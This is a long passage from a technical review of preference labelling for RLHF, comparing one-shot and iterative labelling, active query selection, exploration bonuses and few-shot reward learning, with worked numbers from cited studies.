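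There is better evidence that inconsistent raters can bias the results. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts in their analysis of two RLHF datasets. Stiennon and colleagues had found no benefit from leaving out raters with poor agreement. The results may differ because people probably disagree more about what counts as harmful than about what makes a good summary. On contested questions, a change in the rater pool between rounds could therefore be mistaken for a change in the model.

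### Who waits, and who pays

In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes a typical six-week contract with a labelling company, which delivers a batch of labels each week. The first weeks are for calibration, and developers expect to throw away more of the labels from that period. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. Such a contract might cost about $500,000, which Lambert considers small.

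The price of one comparison depends on how many usable ones the contract delivers. At $500,000 for 50,000 comparisons, each would cost $10, but if a fifth were discarded, each usable one would cost $12.50. By Christiano and colleagues' 2017 estimate, the Atari labels cost less than a cent each. Those raters watched clips lasting a second or two, whereas language raters may have to read a long exchange. Between the first and last Llama 2 batches, the average example grew from 547 tokens (words or parts of words) to 1,008, partly because Meta chose to collect longer conversations. If raters are paid by the hour, as they were for *WebGPT* and by Stiennon and colleagues, longer texts and responses closer in quality probably make later rounds more expensive.

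Training and labelling can also delay each other. While a new model trains, raters must either stop or keep judging the old snapshot. Labelling companies book their workers weeks ahead, particularly for mathematics and coding, so a developer whose new model is late can't easily postpone the work. Lambert describes inexperienced teams that reach the last weeks of a contract still collecting judgements on models they have little confidence in. Labels can also arrive before the developer is ready to train on them, and they describe an outdated model by the time training starts.

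One-shot labelling avoids most of this, since the developer needs only one snapshot and one delivery of labels. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, calls repeated rounds effective but expensive and time-consuming. According to Lambert, many new teams use AI judges or ready-made reward models instead of human labels.

### What developers disclose now

Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular language models, but that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest ones is unknown. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the share of comparisons in each subject area, such as 82% for general English and 7% for coding, but not the total number. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers publish, traces how Meta mixed its own comparisons with public datasets for Llama 2, but found no related information in follow-up work. Such omissions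 don't show whether a developer still uses human labelers or collects their labels in rounds.

Some newer projects report using both human raters and AI judges. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), both groups used nearly the same guidelines, and the AI judges also received up to eight labelled examples with each pair.

According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent human preference datasets released for models come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project.

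## How much does labelling during training gain over labelling once?

Serving fresh model snapshots to raters and retraining every few weeks costs money. The main argument for doing it is *coverage*, because a reward model can learn about excellent answers only if raters see some.

Suppose the starting model gives an excellent answer once in 1,000 tries. In one-shot labelling, raters compare 20,000 pairs of its answers, and about 40 of those 40,000 answers are excellent. If training then raises the rate to one in five, 1,000 new pairs contain about 400 excellent answers, which is 200 times as many per label.

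The new pairs also match excellent answers with each other more often. In the first set, nearly every excellent answer is paired with an ordinary one, and there is only about a 2% chance that the set contains even one pair of excellent answers. The 1,000 new pairs include about 40. Labels on those pairs show directly which of two excellent answers is better, which is the most important distinction for improving a nearly finished policy.

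A policy can make this jump on weak evidence. Under the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the odds of an answer by exp(gap/β), where the gap is its lead in reward over the ordinary answers. Going from one in 1,000 to one in five multiplies the odds by about 250, which takes a gap of only 0.55 when β is 0.1. Raters whose preferences matched that gap would pick the excellent answer only 63% of the time, or in about 25 of the 40 pairs. Raters choosing at random would pick it at least that often about one time in 13. One-shot training can change the policy a lot because of a few noisy labels, and nobody checks the result until the end. The 2017 Pong agent, which received all its labels at the start, was an extreme case.

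### What the theory proves

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) turn this argument into theorems in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. They assume that raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of d known features.

Their guarantee for one-shot labelling depends on what the data covers. The developer lowers the estimated reward wherever labels are scarce and trains the policy on this cautious estimate. The policy then falls short of any rival policy by at most an amount proportional to how uncertain the reward estimate is for the rival's typical answers. If the best policy mostly gives answers that the dataset barely contains, the bound is too loose to be useful. In one variant, the trained policy is, with high probability, at least as good as a reference policy the developer chooses, however poor the coverage.

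Labelling in rounds can remove the need for good initial coverage, provided that the system explores deliberately. In each round, it compares answers from its best current policy with answers from a second policy, which differs from the first where the reward estimate is most uncertain. Some policy in the resulting sequence comes within ε of the best possible after a number of comparisons proportional to

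d² / (γ²ε²)

apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of labels, and so does doubling the number of features. The constant γ depends on how large the feature weights may be. If their overall size can't exceed 1, then 1/γ² is about 26, but with a limit of 5 it is about 22,600. The theorem therefore describes how the need for labels grows and isn't a practical estimate of how many to buy.

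It also does not prove that labelling in rounds always beats labelling once. Xiong and colleagues also analyse a simpler scheme, without deliberate exploration, in which the second answer always comes from a reference policy. Its guarantee depends on how well the old and new data together cover the best policy. They expect the new data to improve that coverage considerably, but they argue this only informally.

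Later theory shows that a system can waste labels even when it collects them throughout training. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) studies methods that favour answers whose reward might still turn out to be high. In one example, one of three possible answers has a reward of 1 and the other two have a reward of 0. If the early comparisons miss the good answer, it remains uncertain how the other two compare with it, and the method favours them because of that uncertainty. It then keeps comparing the two bad answers with each other, which gives no information about the good one. With a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays at least half a point below the best achievable objective for exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the largest reward the method allows for. If r_max is 1 and β is 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds.

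Always using the starting model for the second answer can fail as well. If its answers are nearly always poor, the new answer wins every time, and the labels don't show which of two good answers is better. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the latest policy with one from the policy just before it. They prove a bound on the total shortfall over T rounds that grows in proportion to T^((β+1)/(β+2)), so the average shortfall per round shrinks. The bound also no longer grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. Their proof covers a single prompt with a fixed list of possible answers. The bound gets worse as the list gets longer, and for a language model the list is practically endless.

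### Matching 200,000 labels with 20,000

In a March 2026 experiment, Asghari and colleagues measured the gain for a language model. They compared one-shot labelling, labelling in rounds of 400 batches, online labelling, and online labelling in which the system also chose its queries by how uncertain it was. They trained a Gemma model with nine billion parameters on 200,000 prompts, in batches of 64, and kept another 1,000 prompts for the final test. The win rate was the simulated rater's average probability of preferring the trained policy's answer to the starting model's.

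All four procedures use nearly the same rule to train the policy. Given answers A and B, the reward model predicts the probability p that the rater would choose A. The training signal is p − ½ for A and ½ − p for B. If p is 0.8, the update raises A's log-probability with a weight of 0.3 and lowers B's with the same weight. The KL penalty uses a running average of the policy's past parameters as its reference instead of the starting model, so the policy can end up far from the starting model as long as it changes gradually.

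Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoids the collapse, but Asghari and colleagues found that both reduced performance. They instead added a small positive constant, which they call an *affirmative nudge*, to every signal. For illustration, a nudge of 0.05 would make the signals in the example +0.35 for A and −0.25 for B. This plausibly helps because lowering one answer's probability doesn't control which other answers become more likely. The nudge shifts training towards reinforcing text that the policy already writes.

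The fourth procedure measures the reward model's uncertainty with an added ensemble of 100 small networks, which together increase the model's parameters by less than 5%. Each network combines a fixed random part with a part that learns from the labels, so the networks give different scores where the labels don't yet determine the score. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers, which make 120 possible pairs. Each network makes a prediction for every pair, and the system sends the rater the pair whose predictions have the highest variance.

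The variance is 0.16 if half the members give A a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%, but zero if all of them give it 50%. The rule skips pairs that the whole ensemble rates as even, since a label there would mostly record noise. One prompt asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

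With fewer than 20,000 labels, this procedure matched the win rate that one-shot labelling reached with 200,000. The full system produced this tenfold reduction, and Asghari and colleagues plot the results for the simpler procedures without stating figures. According to a newsletter review, The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, the curves show that labelling in rounds and plain online labelling both helped, but neither matched the full system. Choosing the queries therefore seems to account for a good part of the reduction, although researchers disagree about how much such selection helps in general.

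The curve for labelling in rounds can show the effect of refreshing the policy only after the first round, which takes 25,600 labels. At 20,000 labels, the procedure is still the same as labelling once. Over 200,000 labels, it refreshes the policy seven times. Shorter rounds might have done considerably better at the low end.

The online and one-shot procedures differ in more than timing. Only the online policies get the nudge. They also train on the highest- and lowest-scoring of their 16 answers, whereas the one-shot policy trains on random pairs. After each labelled batch, the online policies learn from another 64 prompts that the rater never sees. Asghari and colleagues tuned each procedure separately, so the comparison between whole systems is fair, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fresh labels.

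They also project a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels. To get there, they fitted the formula

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates of the full system and of one-shot labelling, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants fitted separately to each curve. They then extended both curves far beyond the data. A million labels is five times the number of training prompts, and the one-shot run that supposedly matches it would need a billion. The formula assumes that both win rates climb towards 100%, and the projected saving is very sensitive to the ratio of the two values of b. Growth from a tenfold saving at 20,000 labels to a 1,000-fold saving at a million implies a ratio of about 2.2. With a ratio of 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

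Even the measured result depends on a single simulated rater, which both supplied the labels and scored the trained policies. If that rater overvalues confident-sounding answers, a policy that learns this bias faster will score higher. The rater also draws every choice from the Bradley–Terry formula with fixed rewards, so fatigue and changing standards never affect its choices.

### Fresh answers without fresh labels

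Asghari and colleagues cite earlier studies as evidence that online methods outperform offline ones. Some of those studies collected no new human labels during training. Their methods counted as online because the policy generated new answers during training, but a reward model fitted to the original labels scored those answers. Part of the apparent gain from labelling during training may therefore be achievable without more work from raters.

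Xiong and colleagues compared labelling once with labelling during training, using a three-billion-parameter model and a budget of 77,000 labelled comparisons for each method. A 13-billion-parameter reward model provided the labels and also scored the results. DPO on all 77,000 comparisons at once scored 2.15. *Iterative DPO*, which started with 25,000 comparisons and collected the other 52,000 over three rounds, partly on answers from the latest policy, scored 2.67. In a second evaluation on 100 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, iterative DPO won 42 comparisons against one-shot DPO, lost 13 and tied 45.

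A third policy scored 2.59 although the rater labelled nothing after the initial 77,000 comparisons. To train it, Xiong and colleagues fitted a separate reward model, used it to filter and rank new answers from the policy, and then ran DPO on those answers. They repeated this in several steps because the filter would otherwise discard almost everything. If the best answer beats a typical one by one point and β is 0.1, the filter keeps about one sample in 22,000 in a single step to the target policy, but about 40% at each step if there are 11.

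This method gained 0.44 points over one-shot DPO, against 0.52 for iterative DPO, so at equal budgets collecting fresh labels gained little more than making good use of the old ones. The difference between the two methods was larger when GPT-4 judged the answers. It preferred the third policy on 37 prompts and one-shot DPO on 24, a smaller margin than iterative DPO had over one-shot DPO. However, iterative DPO's answers were about 10% longer than the third policy's, and reward models often favour longer answers. Xiong and colleagues did not combine fresh labels with a separate reward model in this test.

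Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, looked for the cause of such gaps. Their online and offline policies started with the same labelled pairs and used the same loss, a relative of DPO called IPO. The offline policy trained directly on those pairs. The online policy trained on new pairs that it wrote itself, and a model fitted to the original labels picked the winners. The online policy was generally better than an offline policy that had moved equally far from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. A simulated rater with 11 billion parameters supplied the original labels and judged the outcome.

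They then tested whether the online policy did better simply because it had trained on a wider range of answers. They saved every pair from the online run, shuffled them and trained an offline policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order would reproduce the online run step by step. Training on the shuffled pairs gave little improvement over ordinary offline training on most datasets, although a small amount of shuffling did no harm. A policy trained this way seems to need answers close to what it would generate at that point in training, not just a wide range of them.

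Better answers didn't help offline training either. When Tang and colleagues had the simulated rater label answers from the finished online policy, offline training on them barely improved on the starting model. Pairs with at least one answer from the starting model worked better. The online policies wrote better answers than the offline ones, even though their accuracy at picking the winner in stored pairs hovered below 50%, compared with 60–70% for the offline policies. DPO-style training can widen the gap between two answers by making both less likely, and the loser even more so, which improves the ranking without teaching the policy to write the winner.

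However, the shuffled data came close to the online result on a dataset of chatbot conversations, and matched it when Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a simpler loss that only imitates the winning answer. With larger policies, much of the gap between shuffled and online data disappeared on two of three tasks. The order of the data may therefore matter less for today's models, which are far larger than those in these experiments.

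None of this refutes the argument about rare excellent answers, because the shuffling test concerns how a policy learns from stored answers, not how a reward model learns from labels. Tang and colleagues' results support the argument, because the model that picked the winners became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the original pairs.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, attribute a substantial part of the gap to the separate reward model. Their version of iterative DPO collects no new labels. The policy generates eight answers to each prompt, a reward model fitted to the original labels selects the best and worst, and DPO trains on that pair. To isolate the reward model's contribution, they kept the original pairs and changed only the training targets. Ordinary DPO treats the chosen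 answer as certain to be preferred. Their method, *preference distillation*, blends that label with the reward model's prediction. If the reward model gives the chosen answer a 70% chance of being preferred and the two are weighted equally, the target becomes 85%.

On a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the average win rate was 63.3% for DPO, 68.0% for distillation and 72.7% for iterative DPO. The reward model alone accounts for about half of iterative DPO's gain over DPO, and the fresh answers presumably account for most of the rest. Distillation was almost five points behind iterative DPO in this test, although Zhang and colleagues call the two comparable.

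A reward model fitted to the same labels can't add information about the rater, but it is harder to overfit than a DPO policy. It turns each answer into one number through a small final layer, whereas DPO expresses the same preference through the probability of every word. When Zhang and colleagues flipped labels at random, the DPO policy could memorise the random choices, but the reward model could not.

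The reward model makes results worse when the labels are poor enough. With 45% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO fell to 11.3%, while DPO scored 37.6%. The reward model had scored new answers wrongly in every round, and no rater corrected it. Fresh labels could have helped, but the experiment didn't include any.

The studies don't contradict one another, because they give the one-shot policy different tools:

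| Comparison | Fresh labels from the rater | Fresh answers from the current policy | Separate reward model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues: iterative DPO against DPO | Iterative DPO only | Iterative DPO only | Neither | Score of 2.67 against 2.15 |
| Xiong and colleagues: several steps with a reward model against DPO | Neither | Several-step method only | Several-step method only | Score of 2.59 against 2.15 |
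| Tang and colleagues: online against offline IPO | Neither | Online only | Online only | Higher peak on all four datasets |
| Zhang and colleagues: distillation against DPO | Neither | Neither | Distillation only | Win rate of 68.0% against 63.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues: iterative DPO against DPO | Neither | Iterative DPO only | Iterative DPO only | Win rate of 72.7% against 63.3% |
| Asghari and colleagues: online with chosen queries against one-shot | Online only | Both | Both | Same win rate with under a tenth of the labels |

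In the experiment by Asghari and colleagues, the one-shot policy already trained on its own fresh answers, scored by a separate reward model, so neither of these can explain why it needed ten times as many labels. They also tried online training without a reward model, which did slightly better than one-shot labelling but much worse than online training with a reward model. The reward model and the fresh labels evidently work best together.

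Programs produced all of these labels. The human trials at OpenAI and Anthropic are older and gave weaker evidence for labelling during training, and nobody has shown a tenfold saving with human raters.

### When labelling once is the better choice

For a small project, the saving on labels may not cover the extra work. At $10 per comparison, 200,000 labels cost $2 million, and a tenfold reduction would free $1.8 million for engineering. With a budget of 5,000 labels, the same reduction saves $45,000, which a team could easily spend on serving a changing model to raters and debugging the loop. Computing adds to the cost. In the Pythia experiment, DPO took 0.92 hours of training, distillation 1.55 and iterative DPO 2.67. A developer who can collect labels only once can still fit a separate reward model and train on fresh answers, which gave most of the benefit of labelling in rounds in the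 test by Xiong and colleagues.

A fixed set of comparisons also makes experiments easier to repeat. Xiong's, Tang's and Zhang's teams all used the same Anthropic dialogue data from 2022, so other researchers can rerun their methods without hiring raters. An online run with human raters is harder to repeat, because a different random seed leads to different answers, which need new labels. Publishing the log of the run helps only partly, because in the shuffling experiment the pairs lost most of their advantage once their order no longer matched the policy's progress in training.

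One-shot labelling is also easier to audit. A developer can check the whole dataset before any of it influences the policy. If one rater was careless, the developer can delete that person's labels and fit the reward model again. In an online run, the bad labels have already changed the policy, which in turn changed the questions that every other rater answered afterwards. To remove their effect fully, the developer has to go back to an earlier checkpoint and collect new labels from there. An outside auditor would need the sequence of models as well as the labels. For a medical or legal application, where someone may later have to justify the training data, easier auditing could outweigh a considerable saving from labelling during training.

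Finally, fresh labels add little if training will barely change the policy. Tang and colleagues cite Tajwar and others, who found no clear gain from online methods when the best answers already lay within the range of the original data. This may apply to a developer who only wants a different tone or format from a capable model. If the starting model gives an excellent answer one time in five, 20,000 pairs already contain about 8,000 excellent answers. Training that raises the rate to two in five only doubles the number of excellent answers per label, whereas the increase from one in 1,000 to one in five multiplied it by 200.

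## Which comparisons should the person be asked to make?

A policy can write many responses to a prompt, but the labelling budget usually covers only one pair of them. The simplest rule is to draw that pair at random, which takes no computation and covers a wide variety of responses over thousands of prompts. *Active selection* tries to do better by choosing the comparisons that should teach the system the most. This requires an estimate of what the system doesn't yet know.

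### Ignorance and toss-ups

*Uncertainty sampling* uses the reward model's own forecast to estimate how useful a comparison would be, and picks the pair for which that forecast is closest to 50%. The forecast may be near 50% because the model has trained on too few similar comparisons, in which case an answer would help. But the model may also have trained on plenty of them and predict an even split among raters, and then one more vote would change almost nothing.

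An ensemble can separate the two causes. Suppose three predictors, trained on different samples of the same comparisons, each forecast the probability that the rater will prefer answer A:

| | Ignorance | Expected toss-up |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Average forecast | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the average forecast | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of the three forecasts | 0.65 bits | 1 bit |
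| Expected information gain | 0.35 bits | 0 |
| Variance of the forecasts | 0.11 | 0 |

Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. For a forecast p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which gives 1 bit at 0.5 and 0.47 bits at 0.9 or 0.1. The entropy of the average forecast can't tell the two queries apart, because both averages are 0.5. Disagreement can, and both Christiano's team and Asghari and colleagues measured it by the variance of the forecasts.

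*Expected information gain* measures the same disagreement in bits:

gain = H(average forecast) − average of H(each forecast)

Expected information gain is the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about which predictor is right. If the rater picks A in the first query, Bayes' rule changes the predictors' weights from a third each to 60%, 33% and 7%. In the second query, all three predictors gave A the same probability, so their weights stay equal whatever the rater picks.

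Choosing queries by variance usually gives similar results to choosing them by information gain, but not always. If two predictors put the probability that the person prefers A at 0.7 and 0.3, the variance is 0.04. It is also 0.04 if they put it at 0.41 and 0.01. The information gain is 0.12 bits in the first case and 0.21 bits in the second, because a vote for A would nearly rule out the predictor that gave it a 1% chance.

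### Questions that people can answer

A rule that ignores the difference between ignorance and a toss-up also produces questions that people struggle to answer. In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues had a robot choose queries by *volume removal*, which favours the query expected to rule out the most candidate reward functions. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that this rule gives its highest score to a query with two identical clips. The score depends only on the average forecast, so both queries in the table would get the maximum. Volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring query tended to stop at a more useful one.

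Two clips can differ and still be too similar for a person to compare. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, where any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. Volume removal can lead the robot to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. This question splits the range in half, but people can't tell the two speeds apart. Asking about 2 and 8 would split the range at the same point, and most people could answer.

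Information gain avoids such questions without a separate rule favouring easy ones. It is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say, minus the average, over the preferences the person might have, of their own uncertainty about the answer. It is therefore high when the robot can't predict the answer but the person can give it confidently.

Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 people on two simulated tasks (driving a car and tossing objects into baskets) and 12 on a physical robot arm. Each participant answered 15 queries from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced them. They rated the information-gain queries as easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart, and they preferred the behaviour learned from the information-gain queries. The study is small and didn't include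 random queries. In simulations with artificial raters, information-gain queries produced slightly fewer wrong answers than random queries.

An "about equal" button also helps. Bıyık and colleagues assumed that people notice only differences above some threshold. With their settings, the formula predicts that a rater presses the button 46% of the time when two clips have equal reward and 22% of the time when the gap is 2. In the simulations, the button consistently reduced wrong answers.

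Every question also takes time, so they subtracted a penalty from each query's expected gain. They proved that the robot should stop asking as soon as the penalty exceeds the expected gain for even the best remaining query, because later questions can't be expected to teach more than that one. *Beyond Labels* (2026) instead picks the query with the most expected bits of information per unit of effort or response time. By that measure, a query worth 0.2 bits that takes five seconds is better than one worth 0.35 bits that takes 20. The calculation matters most for longer questions. Ranking a set of options always yields at least as much information as picking one from it, and larger sets yield more, but people need longer to answer.

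Other researchers look for hard questions on purpose. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the intuition that near-ties are the most ambiguous pairs and therefore the most informative. The Bradley–Terry formula partly supports this. If an answer's reward is a weighted sum of features, one comparison carries information about the weights in proportion to

p(1 − p) × (difference in features)²

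The first factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.9, so for the same difference in features, a near-tie gives almost three times as much information as a comparison at p = 0.9. Two nearly identical answers also produce a near-tie, but comparing them gives almost no information because the second factor is close to zero. The most useful near-ties are between answers that differ a lot, such as a brief reply and a thorough one, because they show how the rater trades one quality against another.

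The formula assumes that raters stay careful when a choice is difficult. Stiennon's team found that raters agreed with researchers least often on pairs from the same trained policy, which suggests that raters also make more mistakes on hard questions. The two approaches may suit different stages. In Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, selecting questions by information gain produced particularly easy ones at the start. Once a system has asked those, the comparisons it can still learn from are probably mostly near-ties.

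### Is random hard to beat?

A reward model's uncertainty is harder to estimate when the model is built from a language model. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) used human judgements of summaries collected by Stiennon's team. At each step, the system drew 16 comparisons and revealed the human label for the one that looked most informative, up to a total of 4,096 labels. Models trained on comparisons chosen by uncertainty sampling, or by either of two ensemble rules (one based on variance), did not predict human choices significantly better than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

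Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensemble members were too alike because all started from the same pre-trained language model. In a follow-up test, the ensemble's disagreement was only weakly related to its errors, with a rank correlation of 0.36 at best. Raters agreed much more on some pairs than on others, so uncertainty sampling probably failed by picking pairs that split them evenly.

Two years later, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, got a clear gain from the same collection of human labels. They also noted that when labels arrive in batches, a rule that scores each query separately can fill a batch with near-copies of one informative question. They therefore added to the information gain a term that favours prompts unlike those already chosen. To fit human choices equally well, the method needed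 33% fewer labels than random selection on Reddit posts and 68% fewer on news articles. Both studies tested only the model of raters' choices and didn't train a policy with it.

That omission matters because the best comparisons for training a reward model can be poor ones for training a policy. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 30 language models and had an AI judge label one pair per prompt. It used each set of labels both to train an eight-billion-parameter policy with DPO and to fit a separate reward model. The table shows each model's improvement over its starting score, averaged over four benchmarks for the policy and measured on one for the reward model.

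| How the system chose pairs | Gain for the DPO policy | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty about the winner | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for the policy and 0.02 for the reward model as noise. By that standard, choosing pairs by uncertainty was clearly worse than choosing at random for DPO and about the same for the reward model. Pairs with a wide gap in quality worked well for both. A DPO policy trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs beat one trained on 60,000 random pairs. DPO learns from the contrast between two specific answers, so it gets a clearer signal when one answer is obviously better than when the two are close in quality.

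Yet Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, found that pairs with the smallest gap beat random pairs, and that pairs with the largest gap did worst. They trained an eight-billion-parameter policy with iterative DPO and a simulated rater, choosing pairs from eight of the policy's own answers to each prompt. The results probably differ because the two teams measured different gaps. Melikidze and colleagues used a separate model's estimate of quality. Yang and colleagues used the policy's implicit reward, the quantity in the DPO loss, and a large gap there means that the policy already strongly prefers one answer. If the rater agrees, training on that pair changes the policy little. Yang and colleagues also found that using more of the label budget in early rounds than in later ones worked better.

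Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) challenge active selection most directly in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained four policies of up to seven billion parameters with online DPO, which uses newly labeled pairs of answers from the current policy throughout training. AI judges, ranging from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5, supplied the labels and scored the results. The active rule first kept the prompts for which the policy's answers were least predictable, then chose the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward.

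Active selection had no consistent advantage in win rate. Random pairs gave the higher average in 17 of 27 combinations of policy, judge and task. With GPT-5 as the judge, the seven-billion-parameter policy had a win rate of 54.7% with random pairs and 49.0% with active selection. Each cycle of choosing queries and updating the policy took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds without it.

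Active selection seemed to protect one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When it was trained on random pairs to be harmless, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points under one judge and 12.4 under another. With active selection, its accuracy barely changed. The random runs varied so much that some must have collapsed while others did not. But active selection didn't protect models reliably. When Llama-3.2-3B was trained on general instructions with the weakest judge, it lost an average of 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random pairs.

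### What could explain the conflict

These results seem hard to reconcile with the tenfold saving in labels that Asghari and colleagues reported. The most obvious difference is the selection rule. Oh and colleagues had no ensemble to measure disagreement, and their rule tends to select pairs where the policy already strongly favours one option, the kind that did worst in Yang and colleagues' test. Their result is good evidence against that rule, but little evidence about selecting pairs by disagreement or information gain.

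The separate reward model probably matters too, because each label improves its scores for many other answers, including answers that no rater will judge. DPO uses the label only to adjust the policy on that pair, so it gains less from a pair that is useful mainly for the information it provides. This fits the difference between the two columns of Melikidze and colleagues' results.

The baselines also differ. Oh and colleagues compared active selection with random pairs from the current policy, whereas the tenfold saving is relative to one-shot labelling and so includes the benefit of fresh labels. Asghari and colleagues' plain online system is a fairer baseline, because it also generated 16 answers per prompt and sent the rater two of them at random. Only the gain over that system could come from choosing queries.

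One experiment could separate these explanations. Every run would have the same starting model, number of fresh answers per prompt and number of labels. The experiment would compare choosing pairs at random, by ensemble disagreement and by the largest implicit gap, testing each rule with both online DPO and a separate reward model. If disagreement beat random pairs only with a reward model, the training method would be the main cause. If it beat them with both methods, the poor result in Oh and colleagues' study would come from their rule. If it did better with neither, the tenfold saving would have to come from labelling during training. Each combination would need many runs, because a single collapse can badly distort an average of three. People should supply the labels, since simulated raters are never confused by a question, and a second group should judge the final policies.

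The extra computing time is a weaker objection when people do the labelling. If the processor costs $4 an hour, an extra 172 seconds costs about 19 cents, far less than one $10 comparison. The extra time matters more when an AI judge supplies cheap labels or when raters have to wait for the next batch.

Better engineering can also reduce computation. *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that groups similar prompts and generates answers for only a few in each group. The method then concentrates on the groups where the policy most often favours the answer that a reward model rejects, while still sampling the others occasionally. This reduced total computation to about a third of that needed to train on every prompt, with comparable accuracy.

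### Steering the policy towards uncertain answers

Selection is limited to the answers that the policy writes. If the policy gives an excellent answer once in 1,000 tries, only 1.6% of 16-answer batches contain one. An *exploration bonus* gives the policy extra reward during training for answers whose quality is still uncertain, so it writes more of them and raters can judge them.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, base the bonus on what raters have already compared. They describe each pair by a list of numbers, ψ, which records how the two answers differ in the language model's internal representation. The bonus is

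b(ψ) = γ √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ), with V = λI + the sum of ψₛψₛᵀ over all past comparisons s

where γ sets the strength of the bonus, I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant that keeps V invertible. Suppose that a pair differs by one unit in length and in nothing else, and that λ is 1. The bonus is γ before any comparisons, γ/2 after three such comparisons and γ/10 after 99. If the representation keeps tone separate from length, a pair that differs by one unit in tone still earns the full γ. In their experiments, this bonus consistently outperformed earlier exploration methods.

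Some bonuses do not have the intended effect. In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li (2025) examined a common design that raises the reward model's scores wherever a policy could do well after the KL penalty is subtracted. They proved that, under the standard penalty, fitting the reward model with or without this bonus leads to the same policies. Under several related penalties, the bonus favours answers that the starting model already gives often, because the hypothetical policy in the formula is also penalised for departing from that model. Earlier systems still benefited from such bonuses because of approximations in their implementation. Even a bonus that favours uncertainty can waste labels, as in Li and Yan's example of a system that keeps comparing two bad answers.

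Li, Oh and Li's corrected bonus encourages exploration by giving more weight to answers that the policy rarely writes. This seems to help most where good answers are rare. On ordinary prompts with a simulated rater, the gains were small. The best variant raised one model's win rate against its starting version from 78.4% to 81.0%, and another's from 73.1% to 75.0%. The gain was larger after training on 12,000 mathematics problems that the starting model had failed to solve in two attempts, with a program checking the answers instead of a rater. The model then solved 62.8% of test problems at least once in 16 tries, compared with 56.9% without the bonus.

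## How can a few dozen comparisons teach a machine a new task?

Even a small reward model for a simulated robot arm can have more than 130,000 parameters, and fifty one-bit answers can't determine nearly that many. Few-shot methods therefore use earlier knowledge to rule out most possible reward functions before the person answers any questions.

Suppose a user wants a robot arm to close a window. A reward model with no earlier training has to learn from the comparisons that the hand should approach the window, touch the handle and then make the window move. A reward model trained on doors and drawers already rewards reaching a handle and moving it, so the comparisons only have to settle which object to move and in which direction. Earlier knowledge can also come from a language model trained on large amounts of text and code about how things move.

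### Pre-training a reward model to adapt

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, trained reward models on ten earlier tasks so that the models would adapt quickly to an eleventh. They used model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which looks for a starting point from which a model can learn a new task in a few training steps.

Write ψ for the reward model's parameters, Dᵢ for the comparisons from earlier task i, and L for the usual cross-entropy loss. MAML first takes a practice step on each task:

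ψᵢ = ψ − α ∇L(ψ, Dᵢ)

It then moves the starting point so that the losses *after* practice fall:

ψ ← ψ − β ∇ Σᵢ L(ψᵢ, Dᵢ)

The constants α and β set the size of the two steps. The second gradient is with respect to the original ψ, so it measures how a different starting point would have changed the result of practice. MAML then discards the practice parameters ψᵢ and repeats the process from the new ψ.

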